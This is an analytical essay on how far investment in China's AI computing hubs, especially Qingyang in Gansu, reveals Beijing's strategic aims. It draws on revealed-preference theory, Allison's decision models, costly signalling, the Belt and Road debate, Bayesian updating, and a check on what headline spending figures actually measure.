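# Inferring strategic intent from investment behavior in China's state-guided economy

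## Who invests in China and how Beijing sets priorities

In China's state-guided economy, the national leadership announces which industries it wants to grow, and many others decide how much to invest in them. Outside observers often infer the leadership's aims from this investment, and lately they have inferred China's ambitions in artificial intelligence (AI) from its spending on data centres and chips. Whether that inference is sound depends a good deal on who committed the money. Analysts use "the centre" to mean the national leadership of the Communist Party and the central government in Beijing, as distinct from provinces, cities and counties. The centre's strategic intent is what it is trying to achieve, why, and what it would give up to achieve it.

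Qingyang shows the difficulty. It is a city of about 2.1 million people on the Loess Plateau in Gansu, one of China's poorest provinces. Its economy used to depend on oil, gas and coal, and China Daily (2025) placed it among the country's "previously economically less-robust regions". It now has computing centres, which are data centres that sell or supply computing power, in this case mostly for AI. iChongqing reported that their capacity was about 50,000 petaflops at the end of 2024 (one petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second). By the end of June 2026 it had passed 168,000, according to People's Daily's *Una pequeña ciudad del noroeste de China se convierte en un importante…* (2026). In *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects*, Hu and Ma (2026) counted 13 data centres under construction and described a planned cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI processors worth 36.6 billion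 yuan ($5.3 billion).

Foreign coverage usually says China is building computing hubs "to win the AI race", a phrase from the headline of TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces* (2026). Chinese state media describe a more local goal. Xinhua's *AI token boom gives new value to northwest China's computing hub* (2026) says the larger question for Qingyang is whether computing power can bring other industries to the city. Both accounts could be right, since the people in Beijing who favour computing hubs and the people in Qingyang who build them may want different things.

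### Five tiers of government

Luo, Wang and Yang's *Laboratories of Autocracy* (2025) counts 31 provincial-level units, 333 prefectures, 2,853 counties and 40,497 townships below the central government. Qingyang, which English-language reports call a city, is a prefecture whose territory includes whole counties of farmland and wind turbines. Every tier has a government led by a governor, mayor or county head, and a Party committee led by a secretary, who outranks the government head. Counties and the tiers above them make policy, while townships mainly carry it out.

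The Party's Organization Department in Beijing oversees the appointment, evaluation and promotion of officials at every tier, according to Luo and colleagues. In practice, each Party committee picks the leaders of the tier directly below it. Qingyang's mayor therefore answers first to the provincial leadership in Lanzhou, which judges the city's leaders partly on local economic results.

Local governments do most of China's public spending. They fund it with taxes shared with the central government, sales of land-use rights, borrowing, and central transfers, which poor provinces such as Gansu rely on heavily. A city can therefore spend heavily on an industrial park that has no line in the central budget. A central transfer for schools or salaries can also free up local revenue for the park.

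### The investors

The local government prepares the land and provides roads and pipes. Chinese cities commonly do this through a local government financing vehicle, a company that the local government owns and that borrows and builds on its behalf. The practice began when the law barred most local governments from borrowing in their own name. Provinces have been allowed to issue bonds within a quota since 2015, but the financing vehicles still exist.

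A similar arrangement appears in *Gansu Qingyang Eastern-Data-Western-Computing National Hub…*, a proposal at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a multilateral lender in Beijing. The US$410 million loan would fund shared infrastructure such as roads, a water-reuse plant and an electronic-waste recycling facility, but not the data centres themselves. The People's Republic of China would be the borrower. A local company, Qingyang Yunchuang Smart Big Data, would carry out the work, and its contact person is the director of the park's management committee.

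Much of the computing hub at Qingyang, in Gansu, belongs to central state-owned enterprises, which are companies owned by the central government. China Mobile's buildings accounted for more than 65 per cent of the hub's computing power in May 2026, as Chen (2026) reported in *“Token工厂”，为何是甘肃庆阳？*. China Energy News (2026) also found the other two state telecom operators there, along with China Energy Engineering, a state construction group. A central company's provincial branch may be building to meet customer orders rather than carrying out central commands, and ownership alone doesn't show which. A China Mobile manager in Gansu told China Energy News that market demand was driving the pace of construction, and that customers had signed for most of a new building before it was completed, though a manager has every reason to tell a reporter this.

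Provinces and cities also own companies. Gansu Electric Power Investment, which is owned by the province, is developing two million kilowatts of wind and solar capacity to supply the park.

State funds invest public money in companies and projects. Many are guidance funds, which aim to draw other investors into favoured industries. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, has a guidance fund of 2 billion yuan, which had invested 1.085 billion yuan by June 2026, chiefly to support power and computing infrastructure (Zhang and Xu, 2026). The central government has a much larger fund for chips, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund". Banks also provide finance, and the biggest are state-owned. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute noted in DigiChina's forum of China specialists, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), that some major banks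 were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30 per cent.

Private technology firms rent space or bring their own machines. People's Daily reported that Capital Online, a cloud company, runs models such as Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek on its cluster of 10,000 graphics processors in Qingyang. Any single total for "investment in Qingyang" may therefore combine a provincial utility's turbines, a telecom operator's buildings and a cloud company's processors.

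### From a Party decision to a building site

Five-year plans are Beijing's fullest public account of its goals, and each one starts in the Party. On 23 October 2025 the Central Committee, a body of about 200 senior Party members, adopted the *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) for the 2026–2030 plan. The government then drafted the plan, and the national legislature approved it in March 2026.

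The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* "sets out the strategic intentions of the state", according to its preamble in EUCLERA's English translation. Its 62 chapters mention most industries, so a mention alone is weak evidence of priority. The table of 20 main indicators shows priorities more clearly. Eight indicators are binding, which makes governments responsible for meeting them, and these cover schooling, carbon, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy production. The indicators for research spending and the digital economy are only "anticipatory", closer to a forecast that officials should help to come true. No indicator measures computing power or AI. The chapter on computing lists tasks (speed up the national hubs, study the feasibility of very large clusters, lower costs for small firms, explore paths to "general AI") but gives no sum of money.

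A policy signal is a plan, document, speech or slogan that the central government uses to show what it favours, often without committing money or giving a precise order.

Ministries make the signals more specific. For computing, the main document is older than the current plan. In May 2021 four central bodies, including the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning ministry), issued a plan for national computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, and named Gansu among eight hub regions. The closest they came to an order was telling each region to submit a construction plan with a site, a scale and energy standards. In return they offered priority for pilot projects and help with energy quotas, which cap how much energy local industry may use. They offered no specific sum, and they warned against everyone rushing to build at once. They also planned a fairly modest role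 for the western hubs, which would handle storage, backup and offline processing for the rest of the country. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) later added numbers, setting out national computing metrics for 2023, 2024 and 2025 in its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*.

The ministries had named a province and left it to propose the site. They then approved a cluster at Qingyang, in December 2021 according to Seetao. Local officials had wanted something like this for years. The city launched a cloud computing and big-data centre in 2016, iChongqing reported, although Chen describes its digital industry at the time of the approval as almost a blank sheet of paper. So even the project's origin is mixed, because the central government designed the programme after the city had already turned to the same industry.

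The firm orders came from the Gansu provincial government, which issued 40 measures to support the hub in August 2022 (*关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施*, 2022). It directed new large data centres to Qingyang and told cities and counties not to offer land or tax favours to new ones outside the cluster. For companies that came, it waived the capacity charge on electricity until the end of 2025 and let the reserve price of some plots fall to 70 per cent of the national minimum. It also made developing an AI industry one of the cluster's aims, three months before ChatGPT came out. The ministries had not listed that aim for the western hubs.

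The Gansu provincial government's measures include central money in a rather general form. Qualifying firms pay corporate income tax at 15 per cent instead of the standard 25, under a central tax break for western China that covers many industries besides computing. For direct grants, the provincial officials committed only to seeking national funds.

Lower-level local governments can add cash. Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, offers up to 2 million yuan for a computing project and up to 1 million to organisations that use approved computing platforms, under the district government's *渝中区促进算力经济高质量发展若干政策（试行）* (2025). The chain ends with companies such as Zhichuang Blueprint Digital Technology, which obtained a plot of land in Qingyang's park on 8 May 2026 for the first phase of a computing centre, Seetao reported. Industrial land there cost 200,000 yuan per mu (about a fifteenth of a hectare),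 according to Xinhua.

Qingyang's case fits a wider pattern. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* summarises a study by the economists Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu of 768,000 Chinese industrial-policy documents from 2000 to 2022. Central authorities issued 13 per cent of them, provinces 45 per cent and cities 39 per cent. Subsidies appear in 48 per cent of the city documents and 25 per cent of the central ones, while central officials rely more on regulation and market access. Document counts don't measure spending, and one central decision may matter more than many municipal notices. But Luo and colleagues likewise found that 82 per cent of the policies they traced in prefectures' annual work reports from 2004 to 2020 had begun as local initiatives. They add that most central directives let local governments decide whether and when to take part.

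The balance has been shifting towards Beijing. Luo and colleagues found that the share of top-down policies in local portfolios rose by 40 per cent after 2013. Large computing projects now need national approval before construction, according to China Money Network's *China’s Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026). A large data centre that breaks ground under this rule therefore has Beijing's specific consent, which an earlier one may have lacked, but consent alone does not show that Beijing wanted the project.

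### What there is to infer

An analyst studying Qingyang may want to learn which sectors Beijing favours, why it favours them, or how much it would sacrifice for them. Good evidence on one of these questions can be nearly useless for answering the others.

Central officials have backed computing hubs in one document after another since 2021, so the favoured sector is easy to identify without spending data.

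Purpose is harder to infer because the documents state several. In 2021, ministries wanted to move storage and slow computation to places with renewable power. Gansu wanted an AI industry. The drafters of the 2026 plan want cheap computing for small firms, hardware and software under Chinese control, and some exploration of general AI. The same data center would serve any of these purposes, so its existence is weak evidence of which one motivated the investment.

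Evidence of sacrifice has to be a cost that the centre itself bears. In Qingyang, the centre has given up some tax revenue and may put its credit behind a loan, which is modest compared with a 36.6 billion yuan cluster. The binding indicators are only a hint of which goal might take priority if computing conflicted with, say, clean-energy targets, because governments tend to bind themselves to things they can control directly.

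Specialists who have read the same plan disagree about whether China's AI effort amounts to a race for the most capable systems. In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. He found its language about winning the "strategic initiative" strikingly similar to American policy, but granted that Chinese developers can look like fast followers intent on spreading open models. Triolo stressed control of critical technologies and rapid deployment. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China saw a country short of advanced chips trying to waste fewer of them. The writer Johanna Costigan found only a few official signals about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and said officials were steering companies towards uses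 of AI that exist now.

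## What spending can show about a government's aims

The specialists in the DigiChina forum were arguing over the wording of a plan. Spending looks like firmer evidence of a government's aims, because a ministry can write an aim into a document without giving anything up, while money spent on data centres can't also be spent on hospitals. Economists call the formal version of this idea revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938 to study consumers.

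*Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes revealed preference as inferring preferences from observed choices instead of taking them as given. Suppose a shopper buys basket x at prices p, when a different basket y would have cost her no more (p·y ≤ p·x). By choosing x when she could have had y, she reveals that she prefers x. If she later buys y when she could still afford x, her behaviour contradicts the theory, because no single stable preference accounts for both purchases.

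To infer a government's aims from its spending, an observer has to assume that a single decision-maker chose the spending, that the alternatives and their prices are known, and that the decision-maker bore the cost. All three assumptions are doubtful in China's state-guided economy.

A group can make choices that no single ranking would produce. Suppose three ministries vote on pairs of projects. One ranks chips above power lines above schools, another ranks power lines above schools above chips, and the third ranks schools above chips above power lines. Chips then beat power lines, power lines beat schools, and schools beat chips, each by two votes to one. An observer who mistook the votes for one person's choices would conclude that the person's preferences were inconsistent. The hub at Qingyang is even further from the textbook case of a single chooser, because separate organisations chose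 the turbines, the buildings and the processors, and possibly nobody chose the total.

The alternatives a government had are hard to see from outside. Gansu could use the help the ministries offered in 2021 only for a computing hub, so its realistic alternative may have been no hub and no help. Accepting such an offer shows little more than a preference for something over nothing. Philosophers of economics also point out that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If a mayor overestimates demand, machines can sit idle even though the mayor wanted them used.

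Prices mislead in a similar way. The 36.6 billion yuan figure for the planned cluster in Qingyang combines the costs to everyone involved, but companies that came to the city could get discounts on land, tax and electricity. An observer who sees the total but misses the discounts will overestimate how much the companies wanted what they bought.

What spending shows about aims also depends on who pays. Suppose a computing centre costs 100 million yuan. The city puts in 10 million, a higher government grants 40 million, and a state bank lends 50 million, due after the mayor expects to have moved to another post. The mayor's decision shows that he preferred the centre to whatever else 10 million yuan could have done for him, not that he or anyone else judged it worth 100 million.

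Spending comes closer to meeting the assumptions when central officials pick the project themselves and pay for it out of a fixed annual budget. Their choice is then some evidence of the central government's aims. An open-ended tax break is much weaker evidence, because Beijing sets the rate but companies' decisions determine how much revenue it loses.

### One player or several

Political scientists faced this problem in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union was spending heavily on an anti-missile system while appearing to seek better relations with the United States. The New York Times asked what the Soviet objective could be, and the American president called the combination a paradox. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that the combination is puzzling only if one assumes that a single, consistent actor chose both policies.

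Graham Allison called that assumption Model I, or the rational policy model. In this model, the nation has one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives and one estimate of what will follow from each. An analyst explains an act by finding the goal that would have made it reasonable. This is close to revealed preference, with a country in place of the shopper, and Allison compared the nation's goals to a single utility function.

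In Model II, government action is the output of large organisations following their usual procedures. The best guide to what an organisation does is what it was already equipped to do. A telecom operator with a construction budget and a provincial branch builds data centres partly because it routinely builds such facilities. In Model III, action results from bargaining among officials with different interests and unequal power, and the outcome may be one that none of them intended.

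Allison illustrated the difference with chess. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, a careful observer might suspect that separate organisations each move their own pieces by fixed routines. Or several players might be bargaining over every move. The black rook might then help to lose a black knight, which gains nothing for the black side but leaves the rook as the main guardian of the palace.

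Allison thought Model I was a productive shorthand that needed to be supplemented and perhaps replaced. Political scientists who later re-examined his three models thought they needed substantial reformulation. The models work better as a source of questions for an investigator than as precise theories. An investigator studying a data centre in Gansu, for example, can use them to ask which organisation built it, what that organisation normally builds, and who had to agree.

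In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Robert Jervis proposed that people see others' behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. They see a foreign government's finished policy but know little about the internal arguments behind it, so they construct a rational explanation, even though they know such an explanation would not fit their own government. During a dispute between Germany and the United States over Samoa in the late 1880s, agents of both countries behaved provocatively there. Each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders, and became more suspicious. Jervis also cited research on the US House of Representatives, where Democrats and Republicans each tended to think the other party was more disciplined.

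Jervis's title calls these hypotheses, and he supported them mostly with historical cases. They can't establish how centralised a particular government is. Luo and colleagues found that Beijing's share of local policy has grown since 2013, which an observer who corrected too hard for the bias would miss. It may also be sensible to prepare for a coordinated rival even if one is unlikely, because the two possible mistakes can have very different consequences, a point Jervis made about hostility. But those consequences don't affect how likely it is that the rival is coordinated.

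### When a cost makes an aim believable

Some acts reveal intent, and research on signalling helps identify them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can convince other states that they care about something. They can sink costs by paying up front, for instance to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that would bring punishment, chiefly from audiences at home, if they broke it. In the equilibria of Fearon's game models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

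Suppose being believed is worth 50 to a government that really wants something and 10 to one that is pretending. If the signal costs 5, both governments will send it, and observers can't tell them apart. If it costs 20, only the committed government will send it. Spending is therefore evidence of a government's aims only if a government with other aims would have found it too expensive. Even a very large investment can fail this test if it would have paid for itself anyway.

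Domestic investment differs from Fearon's cases because the people building a data centre usually aren't trying to convince a foreign rival of anything. The point about cost still applies, but only to costs that the central government itself bears, and a data centre can earn money back. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's kinds of signal, and found in experiments that reducible costs could improve credibility even when they were low. Money that its owner may recover can therefore still have some value as a signal, though it is weaker evidence of sacrifice than money that can't be recovered.

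Central leaders could tie their hands by setting a public target that they would be embarrassed to miss. The 2026 plan has no such target for AI or computing power, so they could quietly drop the idea of very large computing clusters without breaking a numerical promise.

### The Belt and Road as one plan or many projects

Xi Jinping announced China's Belt and Road Initiative in 2013 as a programme of infrastructure and policy coordination across Eurasia and eastern Africa. Many foreign analysts saw its ports and railways as parts of a single plan to dominate Asia, and perhaps the world. Jones and Zeng (2019) disagreed in *Understanding China's "Belt and Road Initiative"*, arguing that the scheme is extremely loose and driven mainly by domestic interests competing for power and resources, and that its results often diverge from what the top leaders intended.

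Much of their case is that the provinces' plans predate the Belt and Road Initiative. Jones (2019), in *Security Order and State Transformation in Asia*, says the initiative began as a vague slogan, which provinces and companies then filled with projects they already wanted, some dating from the late 1980s. Garcia and Guerreiro (2024), in *What American Policymakers Misunderstand about the Belt and Road Initiative*, trace all six of its official economic corridors to provincial schemes of the 1990s. Their main example is Yunnan, a poor province bordering Myanmar, Laos and Vietnam. Its governor was calling for closer links with South-East Asia in 1989. Provincial officials built ties with neighbouring countries for two decades, and in 2011 the central government endorsed Yunnan's plan to become a "bridgehead" to the region. The neighbouring province of Guangxi wanted the same role, and in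 2004 it was chosen over Yunnan as the permanent host of a large trade fair with South-East Asian countries.

Investment did not follow the Belt and Road Initiative very closely either, and the initiative had no official map. Jones reports that the commerce ministry's annual reports gave two counts of Belt and Road countries for 2017, 59 and 61, while the office in charge of the initiative listed 138. By the ministry's figures, only 13 per cent of China's outbound investment was going to Belt and Road countries. Research that Jones cites found that investment outside the initiative had grown faster than investment within it. It also found that the main motive in project documents from 2014 to 2016 was spare industrial capacity at home.

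The port of Hambantota in Sri Lanka shows how a single deal can be misread. In 2017 Sri Lanka, unable to service its debts, gave a Chinese state company a 70 per cent stake in the port under a 99-year lease, in return for $1.1 billion. Some commentators concluded that Beijing had lent Sri Lanka money to seize the port. But Sri Lankans had discussed a port there for over three decades, according to Jones, and President Mahinda Rajapaksa, who came from Hambantota, had asked China for help. Construction began in 2008, five years before Xi's announcement. The port made a profit of just $1.8 million in 2016, and the lease forbids its use as a naval base. A researcher at a Chinese state think tank told Jones that the deal was a failure for China, though someone in that position might be expected to deny that China had planned to take the port.

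Jones also complains that a believer in the grand plan can fit any result to it, because even large losses can be explained as part of a patient strategy. If a port would count as a sign of strategy whether it made money or lost heavily, its accounts are no evidence of whether a strategy exists.

The opposing case rests on other evidence. In *The long game*, Doshi (2021) argues that since the end of the Cold War China has followed a sequence of strategies to displace the United States, first in Asia and then worldwide. He sees the Belt and Road as part of the effort to build Chinese influence in Asia after the 2008 financial crisis, which Party leaders took as a sign of American weakness. He requires three kinds of evidence for a grand strategy: strategic ideas in authoritative Party texts, institutions able to coordinate a strategy, and conduct that fits it. He thinks a centralised Leninist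 party is unusually able to put national interests above parochial ones. Zhou and Esteban also see a grand strategy in the initiative, arguing that China uses it to frustrate American containment, spread its own norms and build a coalition for reshaping global governance.

The two sides partly explain different things. Jones has good evidence about how projects were chosen, but much less about why Xi adopted them as a signature policy. A leader may take up Yunnan's old plans because they happen to serve his foreign policy. Garcia and Guerreiro doubt the Party's ability to extract geopolitical gains, but they don't rule out that it wants them. Clarke, in *Beijing's Pivot West*, attributes the initiative to both domestic and foreign-policy motives.

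Doshi's naval evidence comes closer to the conditions of revealed preference than the ports do. He writes that after the shocks of 1989 to 1991, Beijing put off buying aircraft carriers and bought mines, missiles and submarines that could keep the US Navy away. After 2008, it invested more in carriers and other ships suited to holding distant waters. Allison's warnings still apply because a navy has rivals inside the armed forces, but one national government chose between known alternatives and paid for them itself, and provinces could not lobby to have old projects relabelled as part of Xi's programme.

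### Three explanations of China's AI spending

Something like the grand-strategy reading is common in discussions of AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI company leaders have also argued that democracies must reach AGI before China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the contrary view that the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

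There are three distinct possible explanations for China's AI spending. The frontier explanation is that the central government mainly wants to lead in the most capable AI, including AGI. The adoption and self-reliance explanation is that it mainly wants AI to be used across the economy and China to stop depending on foreign chips. The local and commercial explanation is that the central government gives only broad approval, and the motives of local officials and businesses drive most of the spending.

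All three can be true together. Central leaders could back one programme at the frontier and push factories to adopt AI, while cities put up most of the buildings for their own reasons. Frontier research can also need domestic chips, so a chip factory might serve two of the aims. Even proof that local motives produced most of the spending would not show what central leaders hope to get from the rest.

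### Putting numbers on the evidence

Jervis also warned that people overlook how well the evidence for their theory may fit other theories. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break out into the Atlantic, and took the ships' course as confirmation. But ships on their way to invade Norway would have taken the same course, and the Germans did invade. Jervis thought the interpretation was too confident, though not foolish. An observer needs more information to distinguish two possible journeys when they share more of their route.

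A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. On the shared part of the route the ratio is about 1, so seeing the ships there should not change anyone's opinion.

An AI building boom can illustrate the method, using hypothetical probabilities. The calculation requires explanations that exclude one another, so each is treated as a claim about what accounts for most of the spending, and each starts with a probability of one third. Suppose the chance of seeing a boom is 0.9 under the frontier explanation, 0.8 under adoption and self-reliance, and 0.7 under local and commercial motives. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance and divides by the sum of the products. The equal starting probabilities cancel, so the frontier explanation's new probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7), or about 0.38. The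 boom is therefore weak evidence for the frontier explanation, raising its probability only from 33 to 38 per cent.

Now suppose the central government orders companies and provinces to pool their best chips in one programme. This would hurt the firms and cities that lost chips and slow the spread of AI through the economy, so a government that mainly wanted adoption would probably avoid it. Let the chance of such an order, given a boom, be 0.5 under the frontier explanation and 0.05 under each of the others.

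| Explanation (all numbers illustrative) | Start | Chance of a boom | After the boom | Chance of the pooling order | After the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Adoption and self-reliance | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Local and commercial | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

One order is far stronger evidence for the frontier explanation than the whole boom, because it is ten times as probable under that explanation as under either alternative. In a historical parallel from Jervis, Hitler's actions were consistent with both unlimited ambition and a wish to unite the Germans while he demanded only areas where ethnic Germans lived. The appeasers changed their minds when he took over the rest of Czechoslovakia, which only unlimited ambition could explain.

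The result depends on the 0.05 chance assigned to the order under each of the other two explanations, and those figures are open to dispute. A government short of advanced chips might pool them just to waste fewer, which was roughly Schaefer's reading of the 2026 plan. If the chance of the order is 0.2 under each of those explanations, the probability of the frontier explanation rises only to 0.60. Knowing what the pooled chips were for would then help, since training one very large model and renting out computing time to small firms would support different explanations.

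Starting opinions also matter. An analyst who starts by giving the frontier explanation 60 per cent, and splits the rest equally among the others, will give it about 64 per cent after the boom. One who starts at 10 per cent will give it about 12. Both can correctly say that the boom supports the frontier explanation, but they end up slightly further apart than they began. If they had seen the pooling order instead (with the original 0.05s), they would give it about 95 and 57 per cent.

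Writing the probabilities down before looking at the evidence gives some protection against fitting the evidence to what one already believes. Jervis found this habit in good judges as well as bad ones. Churchill was right about Hitler, but he did this with each ambiguous event, much as Chamberlain did. Once an event is known, it's easy to decide that one's favourite explanation had predicted it.

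### Thirty-one provinces or one signal

Weak evidence can add up, but an analyst of China can go badly wrong by treating related pieces of it as independent. Suppose a province is slightly more likely to announce an AI plan if the centre is pursuing frontier AI than if it isn't, with an illustrative likelihood ratio of 1.1, and all 31 provincial-level governments announce plans. If they decided independently, the combined ratio would be 1.1 to the power of 31, or about 19. An analyst who began at even odds would then be 95 per cent sure.

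Suppose 31 provinces announce plans in response to one speech from Beijing, and would have done so whatever Beijing's reasons for giving it. The probability of seeing all 31 plans is the probability of the speech multiplied by the probability that the provinces follow it. The second probability is the same under both explanations of Beijing's aims, so it cancels out when an analyst compares them. The 30 plans after the first show that provinces follow speeches, but they don't help the analyst choose between the explanations. If the speech is 1.1 times as likely under one explanation as under the other, so are the 31 plans, and an analyst who gave the first explanation a 50 per cent chance would raise it to about 52 per cent.

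Real cases fall between these extremes, since Chinese cities often copy one another's choice of industry without new instructions from Beijing. If the 31 provinces formed five groups that decided independently, with provinces copying one another within each group, the combined ratio would be about 1.6. The exact number of groups can rarely be known, but a rough guess is better than treating every plan as independent evidence. News coverage should be discounted in the same way, because twenty articles about Qingyang's planned cluster all describe the same cluster.

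An analyst can learn more from a province that departs from the central government's signal than from one that follows it. If a province built heavily despite the ministries' 2021 warning against a rush into computing hubs, that would be some evidence of local and commercial motives. The same behavior in thirty provinces would be stronger evidence if each had its own reasons, but not much stronger if they were mainly copying their neighbours.

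## Checking what a headline figure measures

A headline figure, the sum reported for a plan or project, can be a forecast, a pledge or money already paid. A report that "China is spending 2 trillion yuan" may therefore describe no spending at all. The sum for Qingyang's cluster, for instance, is a plan, while Jiujiang's guidance fund has already paid out the amount it reports as invested. The first practical step is to find out which kind of figure it is, because that affects how far it should shift an analyst's opinion.

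### The ladder of figures

An investment passes through several stages between a leader's speech and a working machine, and somebody may quote a figure at any of them.

| Kind of figure | What proves it | What it can show about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Political target | The text of the plan, naming who must meet the target | What the centre wants others to favour, especially if missing the target would embarrass it |
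| Forecast of investment that a policy will "drive" | The briefing transcript and the calculation behind the forecast | What officials expect or hope that others will spend |
| Announced project | A signed agreement or a filing with the local planning office | That a company and a local government want the project, or want people to think so |
| Registered capital | The company register | Who owns the project company and how much they have promised it |
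| Money raised | Accounts showing paid-in capital, loan contracts, bond documents | Who has put money at risk, and on what terms |
| Money spent | Audited cash-flow statements, government budget accounts | What the payer gave up |
| Equipment installed | Delivery and acceptance records, a live grid connection | Which uses the builder had in mind, since some machines suit training large models and others don't |
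| Equipment used | Processor logs, electricity bills, customer revenue | What the machines do in practice, and for whom |

Figures further down the table are better evidence that an investment is real, but not always better evidence of what central leaders intend. A binding target comes directly from those leaders, even though nobody has spent any money yet. A busy data centre shows demand for computing power, but that demand may come from a video company in Shanghai.

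The amount can shrink between any two stages. A company in Wuhan announced 128 billion yuan for a chip plant that it never finished, and guidance funds often raise much less than their target. Registered capital is the amount that shareholders have promised to pay into a company, which may not have received the cash yet. Under the company law in force since July 2024, shareholders generally have five years to pay.

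Forecasts probably cause the most confusion, because officials tend to announce them together with policies. For example, *“十四五”时期新基建投资情况研究*, a study by the state-owned bank ICBC, forecast more than 4 trillion yuan of new investment in data centres for the 2021–2025 plan period. It multiplied an assumed number of new server racks, over a million a year, by an assumed price of 700,000 yuan each. Exactly a million a year would come to 3.5 trillion yuan over five years, so the forecast implies roughly 1.15 million a year. This calculation doesn't show what the government wanted the racks for.

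Other forecasts include knock-on effects. Capacity Media's *From 5G to data centres… China's $3.8tr investment roadmap for digital infrastructure* reported a forecast of 27.1 trillion yuan by the brokerage Haitong Securities. Only 10 trillion of that was infrastructure, and the rest was related investment that Haitong expected the construction to generate.

The survey of fixed-asset investment is the broadest official source on money spent. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Investment in Fixed Assets in 2024*, it covers every construction project with a planned investment of at least 5 million yuan. The statisticians separate state-controlled investors from others, but a city's financing vehicle and a central telecom operator are both state-controlled, so an analyst can't use the survey to determine which level of government decided to invest.

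China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026) gave the official figure for China's installed AI computing capacity as 1.882 million petaflops at the end of March 2026, 2.5 times the level a year earlier. This is what the machines could do if they all ran, so it does not measure utilisation, the share of capacity in use. Counts of sites can also combine projects at different stages. In *大基建，又一个“4万亿”来了*, the commentator 国民经略 (2026) counted more than 500 AI computing centres in operation and nearly 400 "under construction or planned", a category that includes both half-built halls and proposals.

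### The 2 trillion yuan plan

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that China was preparing to spend around 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) was drafting the plan with other agencies. A day later, Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traced the figure to January 2025, when officials presenting a set of guidelines had projected total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years.

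Press reports of that briefing support Trivium's number. The speaker was Shen Zhulin, deputy head of the National Data Administration. Fan (2025), in *National data infra design underway*, reported Shen's figures as about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year and about 2 trillion over five years. Zhu (2025), in *China to Finish Building National Data Infrastructure by 2029*, added that these were preliminary estimates of what related projects would attract, which makes them a forecast in the terms of the table above.

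NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025) deals mostly with how data is found, shared and traded, rather than with data centres. In the English version from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), three government bodies describe a national catalogue through which users could find public data, data disclosed by companies and personal data. They also want a digital identity system, common software interfaces and exchanges where organisations can trade data. One of the nine chapters covers computing power, as a supporting "compute base", and none gives an investment total.

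| | Guidelines and briefing, January 2025 | Bloomberg's report, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Data catalogues, identity systems and exchanges, plus networks, computing power and security | Connected data centres, most of them run by state firms such as China Mobile |
| Who would pay | Investors attracted by the projects, with a call for more central money | Mainly the state, through sovereign bonds and state funds, with bank loans and private capital as a supplement |
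| Domestic technology | No stated share | At least 80 per cent |
| Timetable | Main structure in place by 2029 | Scattered facilities connected by 2028 |
| Status | Published guidelines, preliminary estimate of investment | Draft in early discussions |

The two overlap. The NDRC had a part in both, both include computing power, and the guidelines also call for connecting data networks and computing facilities in 2027 and 2028. The matching sum is weaker evidence than it looks that they are one plan, because 400 billion yuan a year is a round number that had already been used for another programme and could easily be used again. In 2022 环球网, a Chinese news site, reported that "Eastern Data, Western Computing", the programme of regional hubs to which Qingyang belongs, would bring in more than 400 billion yuan of investment a year.

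The data plan also seems to be proceeding separately. In November 2026 the National Data Administration was still collecting opinions on an action plan for data infrastructure, according to TMTPost's *国家数据局：加快编制《国家数据基础设施建设行动计划》*. On balance, Trivium was right that the sum was old, but it is much less clear that the plan was. Bloomberg's account includes details on funding, operators and suppliers that nobody seems to have given in January 2025.

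The funding matters most for judging intent. If Bloomberg's sources were right and the plan went ahead, the central government would be borrowing to pay for data centres when, as Bloomberg noted, government debt was already limiting other spending. That would be the kind of sacrifice that Fearon's work on costly signals treats as informative. Shen forecasts money from unspecified investors, which would involve hardly any sacrifice by the central government.

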